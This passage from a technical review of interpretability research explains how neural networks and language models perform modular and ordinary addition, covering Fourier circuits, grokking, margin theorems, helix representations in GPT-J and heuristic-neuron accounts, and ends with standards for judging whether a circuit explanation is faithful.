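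A good network need not come close to 1. Suppose that a neuron receives cos x + cos y, where x is w_k a plus a phase and y is w_k b plus a phase, and squares it:

(cos x + cos y)² = 1 + ½ cos 2x + ½ cos 2y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y)

The four waves have variances of 1/8, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/2. Only cos(x + y) depends on a + b alone, so it accounts for 0.5/1.25, or 2/5, of the variance. With ReLU instead of squaring, the fraction is about 0.11, because ReLU keeps the separate waves in a and b, which have most of the variance.

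In the main experiment, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 networks with one layer of 512 ReLU neurons on 80% of the pairs for p = 31. They chose in advance to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. During those updates, every network got all its training pairs right, and its training loss stayed near 1.5, varying by less than 8%. Meanwhile, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to between 0.115 and 0.116. The final fraction is almost exactly what single-frequency ReLU neurons would give, though it looks low.

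At intervals during training, they also fitted new output weights to the hidden neurons, using only the training pairs, without putting these weights into the network. The fitted weights reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs at update 6,500 in every run, while the networks' own weights needed between 9,631 and 11,665 updates. The neurons therefore held enough information to answer most unseen pairs thousands of updates before the networks' own output weights used it well.

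The order was different in a transformer for p = 113 trained on 20% of the pairs. The fitted output weights reached 50% accuracy a median of 1,200 updates after the network did. The fitted weights treated all 56 frequencies alike, although the vector they were applied to contained only 7 to 13 of them. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan kept only the eight frequencies strongest on the training pairs, the fitted weights led the network by a median of 700 updates. The network's own logits, restricted to the same eight frequencies, led the full network by about as much. This measure is similar to restricted loss but doesn't require hindsight, because a researcher can identify the strongest frequencies during training.

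In the 2023 account, the circuit formed after the training loss had almost reached zero. These experiments show that it can also form while the loss is flat at a much higher level, so it doesn't require a nearly perfect fit. They don't show that this is common. The training method moves the hidden weights by a fixed distance at every update, however small the gradient, and Kumar and Sankaranarayanan searched for the p = 31 settings using accuracy on unseen pairs. With one hidden layer, none of the 30 runs for p = 47, 61 and 101 met their main criterion. In the transformer, the training loss rose while accuracy on unseen pairs improved, but the loss rose only because a multiplier on the logits was slowly shrinking. With the multiplier fixed, the loss fell, and none of nine runs passed.

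Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove that learning can continue while the loss stays flat, for networks with one layer of ReLU neurons and no constant terms. One theorem covers primes p from 101 upwards and a specially chosen training set of just under half the pairs. It requires at least p(p² + 3)/2 neurons, or more than 515,000 for p = 101. The other covers a random 80% of the pairs and sufficiently large primes, with p²(p − 1)² neurons. Both start from weights constructed for the proof, and nobody has shown that training from random weights reaches them.

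### Writing the weights by hand

Andrey Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives explicit weights that let a network add modulo p without any training. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) defines the task for a network with no attention or embedding matrix. The network receives two one-hot vectors side by side, and each neuron squares its input. The modulus p is prime, and the target logits are 1 − 1/p for the correct answer and −1/p for every other answer.

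The construction uses neurons like the one in the last calculation. Each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, with phases φ_a and φ_b, and squares the sum. It contributes to the logit of c with weight cos(w_k c + φ_a + φ_b). Multiplying this weight by the term cos(x + y) gives ½ cos(w_k(a + b − c)), the score from the clock algorithm, plus another wave. That wave and all the other products depend on the phases, so they cancel in the sum over enough neurons with different phases.

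If all (p − 1)/2 frequencies are present with equal strength, the scores match the target exactly. For p = 13, the six waves together give a score of 6 to the correct answer and −0.5 to each of the others. Multiplying these scores by 2/13 gives the target values, 12/13 and −1/13. Leaving out a frequency would break the match, because this target has the same strength at every frequency.

The exact solution needs a squaring activation function. The same weights also work with other activation functions, but Gromov had only numerical evidence for this. One smooth relative of ReLU reached 100% accuracy only in very wide networks. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the construction to sums of many numbers. A network with 5,000 neurons, trained to add four numbers modulo 11, learned similar periodic weights. These constructions prove that a Fourier solution exists, but they don't explain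 why training should find it instead of a memorised table, which is also a solution.

### The largest margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization*, proposed a reason why the circuit forms. A network's margin is the correct answer's smallest lead over any wrong answer, across all input pairs. Larger weights increase every lead, so their theorem is about the network with the largest margin for a fixed total weight size.

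*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates the result for networks that square each neuron's input and have at least 4(p − 1) neurons. In any such network with the largest margin, the weights have the same form as Gromov's: each neuron uses a single frequency for a, b and c, its output phase is the sum of its two input phases, and every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

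Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, set out the argument and extend it to sums of several numbers. It has three steps:

1. Replace the highest wrong logit with the average wrong logit. The lead then becomes a sum of separate contributions, one from each neuron.
2. Find the neurons that contribute most for their size. They have a single frequency and matching phases, and all frequencies do equally well.
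3. Combine such neurons so that every wrong answer gets the same logit. The average and the highest wrong logit are then equal, so the network that is best by the easier measure is also best by the real one.

The third step explains why every frequency appears. With frequencies 1 and 5 modulo 13, the wrong answers have scores ranging from −1.33 to 0.69. They all get the same score only if all six frequencies contribute equally.

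For a sum of n numbers, Li and colleagues replace the square activation with the nth power, because a lower power doesn't produce a product of n waves. Their proof then uses a network with 4ⁿ⁻¹(p − 1) neurons, so each additional number quadruples the width. They trained a network to add four numbers modulo 47, using the required 2,944 neurons and half of the 4.9 million possible inputs. Almost every neuron in the trained network had a single frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over all 23 frequencies.

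The theorem assumes that the network has no constant terms and that its training data include every possible input, so the result doesn't cover unseen pairs or grokking. For two input numbers, the proof measures the size of the weights by adding up the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. This is convenient because doubling a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and its term in the sum by eight. Ordinary weight decay adds up squares instead.

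Li and colleagues connect the theorem to training through an earlier result. If the training loss includes a penalty on this measure of size, the network with the lowest possible loss approaches the largest margin as the penalty becomes very small. But training may not find that network, so these results don't fully support Li and colleagues' description of their analysis as an explanation of why training prefers Fourier circuits.

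The prediction that the largest margin requires every available frequency fits simple networks well. The 512 neurons in He and colleagues' network used all 11 frequencies available for p = 23. Transformers don't fit the prediction. For p = 113, the largest margin would need 56 frequencies, but Nanda and colleagues found five. McCracken and colleagues traced the difference to the architecture. Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learned nearly all the frequencies, but adding a trainable embedding matrix or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful, for reasons they don't know.

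### How many frequencies are enough

McCracken and colleagues explain how a network can work with only a handful of frequencies by comparing it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which describes when a number can be reconstructed from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Many numbers satisfy each condition, but only 10 satisfies both. The theorem guarantees a unique solution because 7 and 13 have no common factor greater than 1 and the range contains 7 × 13 = 91 numbers.

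A prime modulus can't be split up like this, so McCracken and colleagues replace sets of numbers that share a remainder with approximate cosets, sets of neighbours on the circle of one frequency. For p = 13, the numbers within two steps of 3 on the frequency-1 circle are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. On the frequency-5 circle, where neighbours differ by 8, they are 0, 8, 3, 11 and 6. Only 3 is in both sets. A network doesn't use sets with sharp boundaries, but adding the waves for the two frequencies has a similar effect, because only the correct answer is at the peak of both.

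In the resulting procedure, called the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, the network uses a few randomly chosen frequencies, in a number proportional to the logarithm of p. For each frequency, it forms neurons whose phases pick out different approximate cosets containing the answer. The output weights then add up the evidence from all these neurons. Clock and pizza circuits both fit this description.

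McCracken and colleagues estimate how many frequencies are needed. Suppose that a network uses m frequencies drawn at random, each contributing a wave of height 1 to the logits. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every wrong answer by more than δm if

m > [2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For p = 59, a success probability ρ of 0.9 and a margin parameter δ of 0.1, the numerator is 8.16 + 3.22 = 11.37 and the denominator is 3.45 − 1 = 2.45. The quotient is 4.65, so five frequencies are enough. The correct answer then scores 5, and every wrong answer scores less than 4.5.

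McCracken and colleagues state this as a theorem, but their appendix calls the derivation a heuristic. They replace 1 − cos x with x²/2, which is accurate only for small x and never smaller than the true value, so this step overstates the lead. A later approximation raises the number of frequencies required. Without it, their inequality already holds for four. The formula therefore gives a reasonable estimate of how many frequencies are enough, but it does not guarantee that this number is sufficient or that it is the smallest that works. It also does not show how many neurons each frequency needs.

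The formula's most important prediction is that the number of frequencies grows slowly with p. At the same settings, it gives 6 frequencies for p = 113 and 9 for p = 4,013. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers with moduli from 7 to 4,013 and found that a logarithmic curve fitted the number of frequencies very well. The absolute numbers are weaker evidence, because they depend on ρ and δ. With δ = 0.156 and ρ = 0.5, the formula reduces to m > ln p, which matches the networks McCracken and colleagues trained with moduli near 90, but they say it isn't clear which values of ρ and δ describe a real network. The five networks that Nanda and colleagues examined for p = 113 had only three to five key frequencies each. That doesn't contradict the formula, since fewer frequencies may also work and training doesn't produce frequencies at random.

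### Whether such an abstract procedure is an algorithm

McCracken and colleagues compare their procedure to breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores a network of points by visiting all the neighbours of a point before moving further out. It is the same algorithm whichever data structures a programmer uses to implement it. In their view, clock and pizza circuits are likewise two implementations of one procedure.

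The comparison is not entirely convincing, because replacing a clock circuit with a pizza circuit changes the result, while changing the data structure in breadth-first search doesn't affect which points it finds at each distance. For 11 + 5 modulo 13, switching from clock to pizza reduces the correct answer's lead from 1.31 to 0.28. The two circuits also differ in how they combine a with b, which is the only difficult step in the task, and the abstract procedure doesn't specify how to do it.

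The idea of approximate cosets also adds little to the finding that neurons carry waves. McCracken and colleagues prove that if first-layer neurons follow the simple-neuron model, they fire only on approximate cosets. But the numbers at which a wave is positive are always neighbours on its circle, and the paper's appendix notes that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem. Observing approximate cosets in a network is therefore no additional evidence once the waves are known.

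The appendix also refers to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical form of that procedure. McCracken and colleagues place their solution at the level of the problem, which is hard to reconcile with calling it an algorithm. The solution also goes beyond stating the problem. It implies that a network splits the work among a few frequencies and adds the results, which rules out a memorised table, and it led to the prediction of logarithmic growth. It is best understood as a description of a family of algorithms. Researchers can use it to anticipate what they will find in a new network, but they still need to analyse how that network multiplies or averages its waves.

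### Competition between frequencies

He et al. studied the remaining question of how a neuron with random weights ends up with one frequency, using networks with a single hidden layer. At the start, each neuron's weights contain every frequency. For each frequency k, the input weights have a wave of amplitude α and phase φ, and the output weights have a wave of amplitude β and phase ψ. In a trained network, ψ is twice φ, so the important quantity is the mismatch D = 2φ − ψ.

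The early course of training can be worked out if the neurons square their inputs, the weights are very small and the training data include every pair. The loss is then approximately

ln p − ½ Σ α²β cos D

where the sum runs over all neurons and all frequencies. No term mixes two neurons or two frequencies, so at this stage each frequency in each neuron develops independently. Reducing the loss turns D towards zero and makes α and β grow. The amplitude β grows at a rate proportional to α² cos D, so waves that are already large and well aligned grow fastest.

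Small initial differences therefore become large. If α and β grow in proportion, a wave grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size. If two aligned waves start at 1 and 0.8, the smaller one has reached only 2.9 by the time the larger one reaches 10. A mismatch of 60 degrees would halve a wave's initial growth, since cos 60° is 0.5.

He and colleagues prove that the frequency with the largest initial amplitude and the smallest mismatch comes to dominate its neuron. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates. The proof assumes small random weights, a squaring activation function, and training in infinitely small steps on all the pairs. It covers the early part of training, before the neurons start to influence one another through the shared loss. Their simulations of individual neurons followed the predicted pattern.

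A neuron with one frequency still can't add. According to He and colleagues, its contribution to the logit of c is proportional to

cos²(w_k(a − b)/2) · [cos(w_k(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(w_k c + 2φ) + cos(w_k(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The first wave in the square brackets favours the correct answer. The second is twice as tall and doesn't depend on a or b, so a single neuron mostly favours candidates unrelated to the question. But only the two unwanted waves depend on φ, so four equally strong neurons with phases of 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees are enough to cancel them and keep the useful one. Doubling these phases gives 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and multiplying them by four gives 0, 180, 360 and 540 degrees. In both cases, the waves add up to zero.

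He and colleagues describe this as majority voting among the neurons, which is slightly misleading because the result depends on the neurons' errors balancing out, not on most neurons favouring the correct answer. They prove that the correct answer gets the highest logit in an idealised network where every frequency has the same number of neurons, all neurons are equally strong, the output phases are exactly doubled, and the phases cancel as in the example. When they compared networks with a fixed number of neurons, the correct answer had the largest lead in those that used every frequency with balanced phases, in line with the margin theorem.

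The lottery explains why simple networks use every frequency. If each of 512 neurons draws one of 11 frequencies independently and with equal probability, the chance that any frequency is missing is negligible. This reasoning fails for the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. With 56 frequencies and 512 independent draws, the chance of missing even one is about half a percent, but only 5 of the 56 became key frequencies. The draws in that network therefore can't have been independent. Its neurons all receive input through one embedding matrix, which suggests that frequencies compete across the whole network before or while they compete within each neuron. The theorems for networks without an embedding matrix don't cover that competition.

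## Looking for Fourier circuits in larger models

The networks described so far learned a single operation table. A language model has many thousands of tokens (units of text), of which a few hundred are numbers, and it has to pick the numbers out of a sentence before it can add them. Ordinary addition also has no modulus, so no fixed set of waves fits the whole task exactly. A large model may use several methods at once. Researchers can run it on every pair of two-digit numbers in one wording, but not on every possible wording.

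Some researchers have trained networks on problems that contain modular addition and are only slightly removed from the toy task. Others have looked for waves in language models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text.

### Modular addition inside a larger task

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sums modulo 59 in which a variable could stand for either number. For example, an input might contain c = 1, b = 17 and a = 42, followed by b + 19, so the network has to look up b before it can add. Each layer has one attention head, and only the second layer has neurons. About 30% of the pairs never appeared in training in any form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 was also missing whenever c was 1. The network still got 99.4% of the missing sums right.

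The model uses both layers to look up a variable. In the first, the position of each assigned number receives the name of the variable before it, and the "=" position receives the names of the variables to add. In the second, "=" attends to the numbers whose stored names match. The neurons then receive nearly the same vector for b + 19 as for 17 + 19 when b is 17. To check that one circuit handles both cases, Exoo and colleagues isolated the path from the second layer's attention values through the neurons to the logits and fed it every pair of numbers directly. The path gave the correct answer for 99.94% of the pairs.

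This is strong evidence that the isolated part does addition, but it doesn't show how. The evidence for waves is one neuron, whose pre-activation closely matches a wave in a plus a wave in b, both of frequency 11. The test is designed so that the isolated part adds the two numbers' vectors before they reach the neurons, as in Zhong and colleagues' networks with constant attention. Attention therefore can't be multiplying the waves, and the circuit should be closer to the pizza algorithm than to the clock algorithm.

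The network's most instructive failure was in the look-up. It learned to add plain numbers within about 5,000 training steps, and its accuracy on sums with variables jumped soon afterwards. But until about step 14,500 it failed on two-variable sums with b on the right, because "=" attended too weakly to b and retrieved the wrong number. In a second training run, the same thing happened with the variable k on the left. Training had excluded some variables from one side of the sum, although the paper is inconsistent about which side b was excluded from. The addition circuit worked throughout, so testing only that circuit would not have revealed the fault.

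### Drawing the answer

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, posed modular addition as an image task. Their network is a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The letters A to W stand for the numbers 0 to 22, so given pictures of D (3) and F (5), the network has to generate a picture of I (8). A separate image classifier then reads the result. They trained on 90% of the pairs, and whenever they held out a pair, they also held out the same pair in reverse order.

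Kim and colleagues first used a single fixed picture for each letter. Four of the 11 frequencies (1, 3, 7 and 9) stood out. The attention weights and the vectors copied by attention contained waves in one input, while the neurons' pre-activations contained mostly products of waves in a and b. They projected the pre-activations onto directions corresponding to the answer's picture. At each of the four frequencies, the products from the angle-addition rule explained 87% to 96% of the variance, with the right signs and almost equal coefficients.

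Those products are present before the neurons apply their nonlinear function, so attention must have made them. This is the clock as Zhong and colleagues narrowly define it, which *On the geometry and topology of representations* claimed does not occur in practice. The diffusion model has 16 attention heads and draws images, so this result doesn't settle what happens in the transformers the two groups disagreed about. It is still a good candidate for a counterexample. The evidence is a fit to the activations, and removing the four frequencies would show whether the drawings depend on them.

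With 256 handwritten versions of each letter, the same design failed to generalise, even when it was made wider. Pictures of the same letter differed too much for attention to treat them as the same number. Kim and colleagues then added a layer of neurons before attention, which grouped the pictures by letter, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose to 94%. A standard two-layer design also generalised. The toy networks didn't have this problem because a one-hot vector already identifies the number.

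To find out when the network does the addition, they replaced the unfinished picture at one of the 50 denoising steps with a wrong letter, added the same amount of noise, and let the process continue. The network could correct the letter early on, but never from step 20 onwards. Over the same steps, the strength in the neurons spread from a few frequencies to many. The step where this spreading accelerated most predicted the step where correction failed, with an R² of 0.84 across moduli from 23 to 47 and two sets of characters.

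Kim and colleagues interpret this as a switch from arithmetic to visual refinement. The timing fits, but falling noise could cause both changes. A wrong letter is easier to see when there is less noise, so the network may simply rely more on what is already in the picture.

### Which waves suit ordinary addition

In language models, a wave is easier to describe by its period T, the number of steps after which it repeats. (With a modulus p, frequency k has period p/k.) A circle of period 10 places all numbers with the same last digit at the same point, and each step is a turn of 36 degrees. On that circle, the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same point as 180 degrees, or five steps, so the sum of the two numbers ends in 5. On a circle of period 100, where a step is 3.6 degrees, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which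 add up to 342 degrees, or 95 steps. This method needs no carrying because each angle depends on the whole number and not on one digit.

Periods of this kind appear in language models. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, 2024) applied the DFT to the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and found peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark (*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, 2025) found peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J (6 billion parameters). They also chose a period of 100, partly because it was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

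Peaks at the short periods show that a model represents last digits, but not that it adds them by rotating circles. Each of these periods fits into 10 a whole number of times, so the waves depend only on the last digit. Conversely, anything that depends only on the last digit is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. A model that stored last digits in an arbitrary table would therefore have peaks at the same periods.

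The period of 100 is also uncertain because Kantamneni and Tegmark studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99. These numbers cover only one cycle, so the wave doesn't repeat within that range. The first principal component of GPT-J's number vectors also jumps at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

They combine the waves with a straight line, since larger numbers also lie further along one direction. The result is a generalised helix:

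h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Here h(a) is the model's activation vector for the number a, and C is a matrix found by regression. The formula has nine functions of a, but the sine of period 2 is zero at every whole number, so only eight contribute.

If a model scored answers with these four waves alone, all equally tall, 36 + 59 would come out as follows.

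| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 94 and 96 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 and 105 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 45 and 145 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 195 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The correct answer scores well above its neighbours but only slightly above the numbers 10 away. GPT-J's errors fit this pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. A failure to carry would also produce answers that are 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that those errors were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

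The waves can't separate 95 from 195, so the model needs the straight line or a longer wave for that. Many of GPT-J's neurons add a wave of period 200 to the logits.

A model could in principle add numbers using only their positions on a straight line, but those positions would have to be extremely precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997 and then added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums up to 100, this method got fewer than 20% of the answers right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80%. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the model uses circles because small errors matter less on them.

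### Removing and replacing the waves

Since word embeddings that do no arithmetic contain waves too, the stronger evidence comes from interventions.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly. They then filtered the output of every attention layer, every neuron layer, or both. The filter removed either all the fast waves (those with a period of about 10 or less) or all the slow waves that each output contributed to the scores of the number tokens, while changing the output as little as possible.

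| Filtered layers | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Neurons | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the neuron layers, the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that neuron layers mostly use slow waves to estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers mostly use fast waves to find its last digit.

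The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but the second needs a qualification because the neuron layers' fast waves matter more than the middle row of the table suggests. When fast waves have already been removed from attention, removing them from the neuron layers too lowers accuracy from 78.4% to 27.1%, so the neuron layers seem to act as a partial backup. The filter removes about 210 of the 260 available frequencies, so the test shows that the model needs fast waves, but not that it specifically needs those with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

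Training from scratch gives some evidence that these periods matter. GPT-2-XL learned the same task from random weights with 94.4% accuracy, and neither its embeddings nor its logits had peaks at short periods. Its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller model, GPT-2-small, reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% in all five runs that started with fixed embeddings from a pretrained model. Pretrained embeddings also contain other information about numbers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the waves. Networks trained on modular addition develop waves from the task alone, but in these experiments the waves came from pretraining on text, and a model could learn ordinary addition fairly well without them.

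Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the fitted helix by giving GPT-J a sum a′ + b and replacing the activations at a′ with the helix's values for a different number, a. If the model uses the helix, the logit of a + b should rise. The next table compares this rise, at the best layer, with the rise from inserting the model's real activations for a.

| Inserted in place of the real activations | Rise in the logit | Share of the full effect |
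|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 82% |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 | 37% |

This is better evidence than a filter, because the formula is the model's only source of information about *a*. The helix also works better than principal components with the same number of dimensions but no prescribed shape. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, inserting it had no useful effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything. Removing the helix directions did about as much damage as removing the whole activation vector. The straight line adds little to the circles, probably because the wave of period 100 already gives the size of a two-digit number.

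The helix explains less in other tasks. It recovered only 66% of the full effect when GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, and 68% when the prompt asked for x in x − a = 0, where the model only has to repeat a. The principal components did better in both cases. GPT-J's number vectors must therefore contain information outside the helix that the model uses for these tasks and may need less for addition.

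None of these tests shows what a single period does, but swapping only the short periods would. In 36 + 59, a researcher could replace the waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 for 36 with those for 72, and leave the line and the wave of period 100 unchanged. The answer should then be 91, because it would end in 1 but stay near 95. Swapping the whole number would give 131.

### How the model forms the sum

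Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J adds with a version of the clock. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. Neuron layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits. A few attention heads also help with the last two stages.

They support this with more replacements. At some layers, a nine-function helix for a + b replaced the last position's activations better than 27 principal components. About 4,600 of GPT-J's neurons, or 1%, were enough to answer 80% of the prompts correctly with all others set to their average values. They then replaced those neurons' pre-activations with sums of waves and lines in a, b and a + b, and kept about 75% of the performance. Waves in a and b dominated the fits in the earlier neuron layers, while waves in a + b dominated in the later ones.

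Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons use the angle-addition rule, but they couldn't isolate the multiplication step. The neurons turn waves in a and b into waves in a + b, but the Pizza algorithm does too, so this doesn't show which method they use. The neurons that build the new helix receive mostly separate waves in a and b, much like the first-layer neurons of small transformers. "Clock" is therefore a reasonable name for what this part of GPT-J achieves, but how it does so remains unknown. The evidence is weaker for other models. The sum's helix fitted Pythia-6.9B about as well as GPT-J, but it had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which was by far the most accurate of the three, at 98%. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified algorithms.

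Their account gives attention a different role from the one that Zhou and colleagues found. In GPT-J, attention mostly carries information and the neurons calculate, while in GPT-2-XL, removing fast waves from attention's output does the most damage to the last digit. Both could be true of the same model, because filtering attention's output removes waves whether attention computed them or only moved them. In GPT-J, for example, five of the 20 most important heads take the finished helix for a + b, which neurons made earlier, and send it to the logits. GPT-2-XL had also been fine-tuned on addition, which might have changed how its layers divide the work.

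### Heuristics instead of an algorithm

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, and concluded that the models have no single algorithm for arithmetic. They tested all four basic operations, with numbers and answers up to 1,000 for Llama 3 8B, their main example.

They first replaced each part's activations with those from another prompt to find which parts mattered. The resulting circuit contained most of the MLP layers and a few attention heads. It kept 96% of the correct answer's logit, on a scale where 0% is the result with every part set to its average and 100% is the full model's result. Within the circuit, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough. For each operation, about 45% of the important neurons were important only for that operation.

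Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation over all pairs of inputs and found patterns that people can describe. One neuron in Llama 3 8B fires for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an input is even or lies in a certain range. They call each pattern a heuristic and the whole collection a bag of heuristics. Many neurons each raise the logit of the correct number slightly, and no single neuron computes the answer.

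They defined the types of heuristic by looking at neurons, then assigned a neuron to a type if at least 60% of the prompts that activated it most strongly matched that type. This covered 91% of the important neurons. The labels predict which neurons matter for which sums. Switching off all neurons of one type reduced accuracy on prompts that fitted the heuristic by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and reduced it less on prompts that didn't fit. Switching off neurons of several types that applied to the same prompt reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons of types that didn't apply.

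The bag of heuristics also seems to develop differently from the circuits in networks that grok. Across training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics accumulated gradually, and Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. But the first checkpoint they examined could already do arithmetic, so their analysis doesn't cover what came before that.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in a more recent model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. A blog post, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model – Review*, describes their addition example as a set of learned heuristics and look-up tables. One feature, a pattern of activation with a recognisable meaning, is active when one input ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes outputs ending in 5.

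### One sum in each account

All of these accounts describe a mechanism that, for 36 + 59, favours answers ending in 5. The three studies of open models also describe how the models get the approximate size of the answer.

| | Last digit: 5 | Size: about 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Fast waves, mostly from attention, favour numbers ending in 5 | Slow waves, mostly from neurons, favour numbers near 95 |
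| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 turn to the sum | The circle of period 100 turns to the sum, and the line helps |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Neurons fire for particular remainders, such as odd answers | Neurons fire for ranges that contain the inputs or the answer |

The two accounts disagree partly because they describe different stages. The helix describes how the model stores numbers, while the heuristics describe what individual neurons respond to. A neuron that reads a wave of period 10 in a + b fires most when the sum has a particular last digit, so Nikankin and colleagues could label it a heuristic while Kantamneni and Tegmark fit it with a wave. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features, but consider them only part of the mechanism because many other features contribute.

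The two groups give similar explanations for mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues found that slightly more heuristic neurons applied to prompts the model got wrong than to prompts it got right, but on the wrong ones those neurons raised the correct answer's logit less. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced GPT-J's answers that were off by 10 to the step that turns the sum into logits. In both cases, the model seems to have the relevant information but not to raise the correct answer's logit enough.

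Their accounts of size do conflict. A wave of period 100 that favours 95 must favour 195 equally, whereas a neuron for the range from 90 to 100 shouldn't respond to 195. The subtraction neuron for 150 to 180 seems to detect a range, since a wave of period 100 would also make it fire for answers from 50 to 80. Sums of two-digit numbers span too few values for such a wave to repeat much, so the helix has passed its main tests where waves and ranges are hardest to tell apart. Running those tests on three-digit numbers in the Llama models, which represent each number up to 999 as a single token, would be much more informative.

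The accounts of the last digit disagree about whether the model uses a rule or a look-up table. A circle of period 10 handles all 100 pairs of last digits in the same way, and its neurons should respond almost as strongly to neighbouring pairs as to the pair that activates them most. A look-up feature for 6 and 9 should respond to that pair but not to 6 and 8. Both mechanisms would give the right answer for 36 + 59 and produce peaks at the short periods in the spectrum. A table with a separate entry for each digit should also produce a peak at period 3.33, but neither Zhou and colleagues nor Kantamneni and Tegmark list that period among the main ones. This is weak evidence against a pure table in the models they studied, but it doesn't rule out a mixture, and it isn't evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku.

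## Judging whether the circuit is a faithful explanation

Experiments support both the helix and the bag of heuristics as accounts of how GPT-J does arithmetic, although the two accounts conflict. Researchers use several standards for faithfulness, and whether either account is faithful depends on which standard is applied.

### Five standards

The easiest standard to meet is that the circuit gives the same outputs as the whole network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the isolated circuit and the full network give different answers. Comparing logits is stricter, because very different logits can still produce the same answer.

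It is harder for a circuit to respond to interventions, such as swaps between inputs, in the same way as the network.

Completeness and minimality concern which parts belong in the circuit. *Evaluating Explanations* takes its definitions of both from earlier work on language models. Here C is the circuit, M is the whole network, and F measures how well either performs.

- A circuit is complete if, for every set of parts K inside it, F(C without K) is close to F(M without K). If the network copes with losing K but the circuit doesn't, the circuit is missing a backup.
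- A circuit is minimal if every part v makes a difference in some situation. There must be a set K of other parts such that, once K is gone, removing v as well changes F a lot.

Finally, an explanation is unique if no incompatible explanation passes the same tests.

| Standard | Evidence from the main network of Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Same outputs | Met for the answers; roughly met for the logits (95% of the variance) |
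| Same response to interventions | Met for removing frequencies; no reported test of swapping single frequencies between different sums |
| Completeness | Largely met for frequencies; not met for neurons, since 79 have no clear role |
| Minimality | Met for the five key frequencies if loss is the measure; no reported test for each neuron |
| Uniqueness | Not established |

An ablation by Nanda and colleagues supports completeness. When they removed the ten directions that W_L uses, the rest of the network did worse than guessing. This is the completeness test with K as the whole circuit, and it rules out a backup outside those directions that could do the task alone. A second algorithm could still exist inside the same ten directions.

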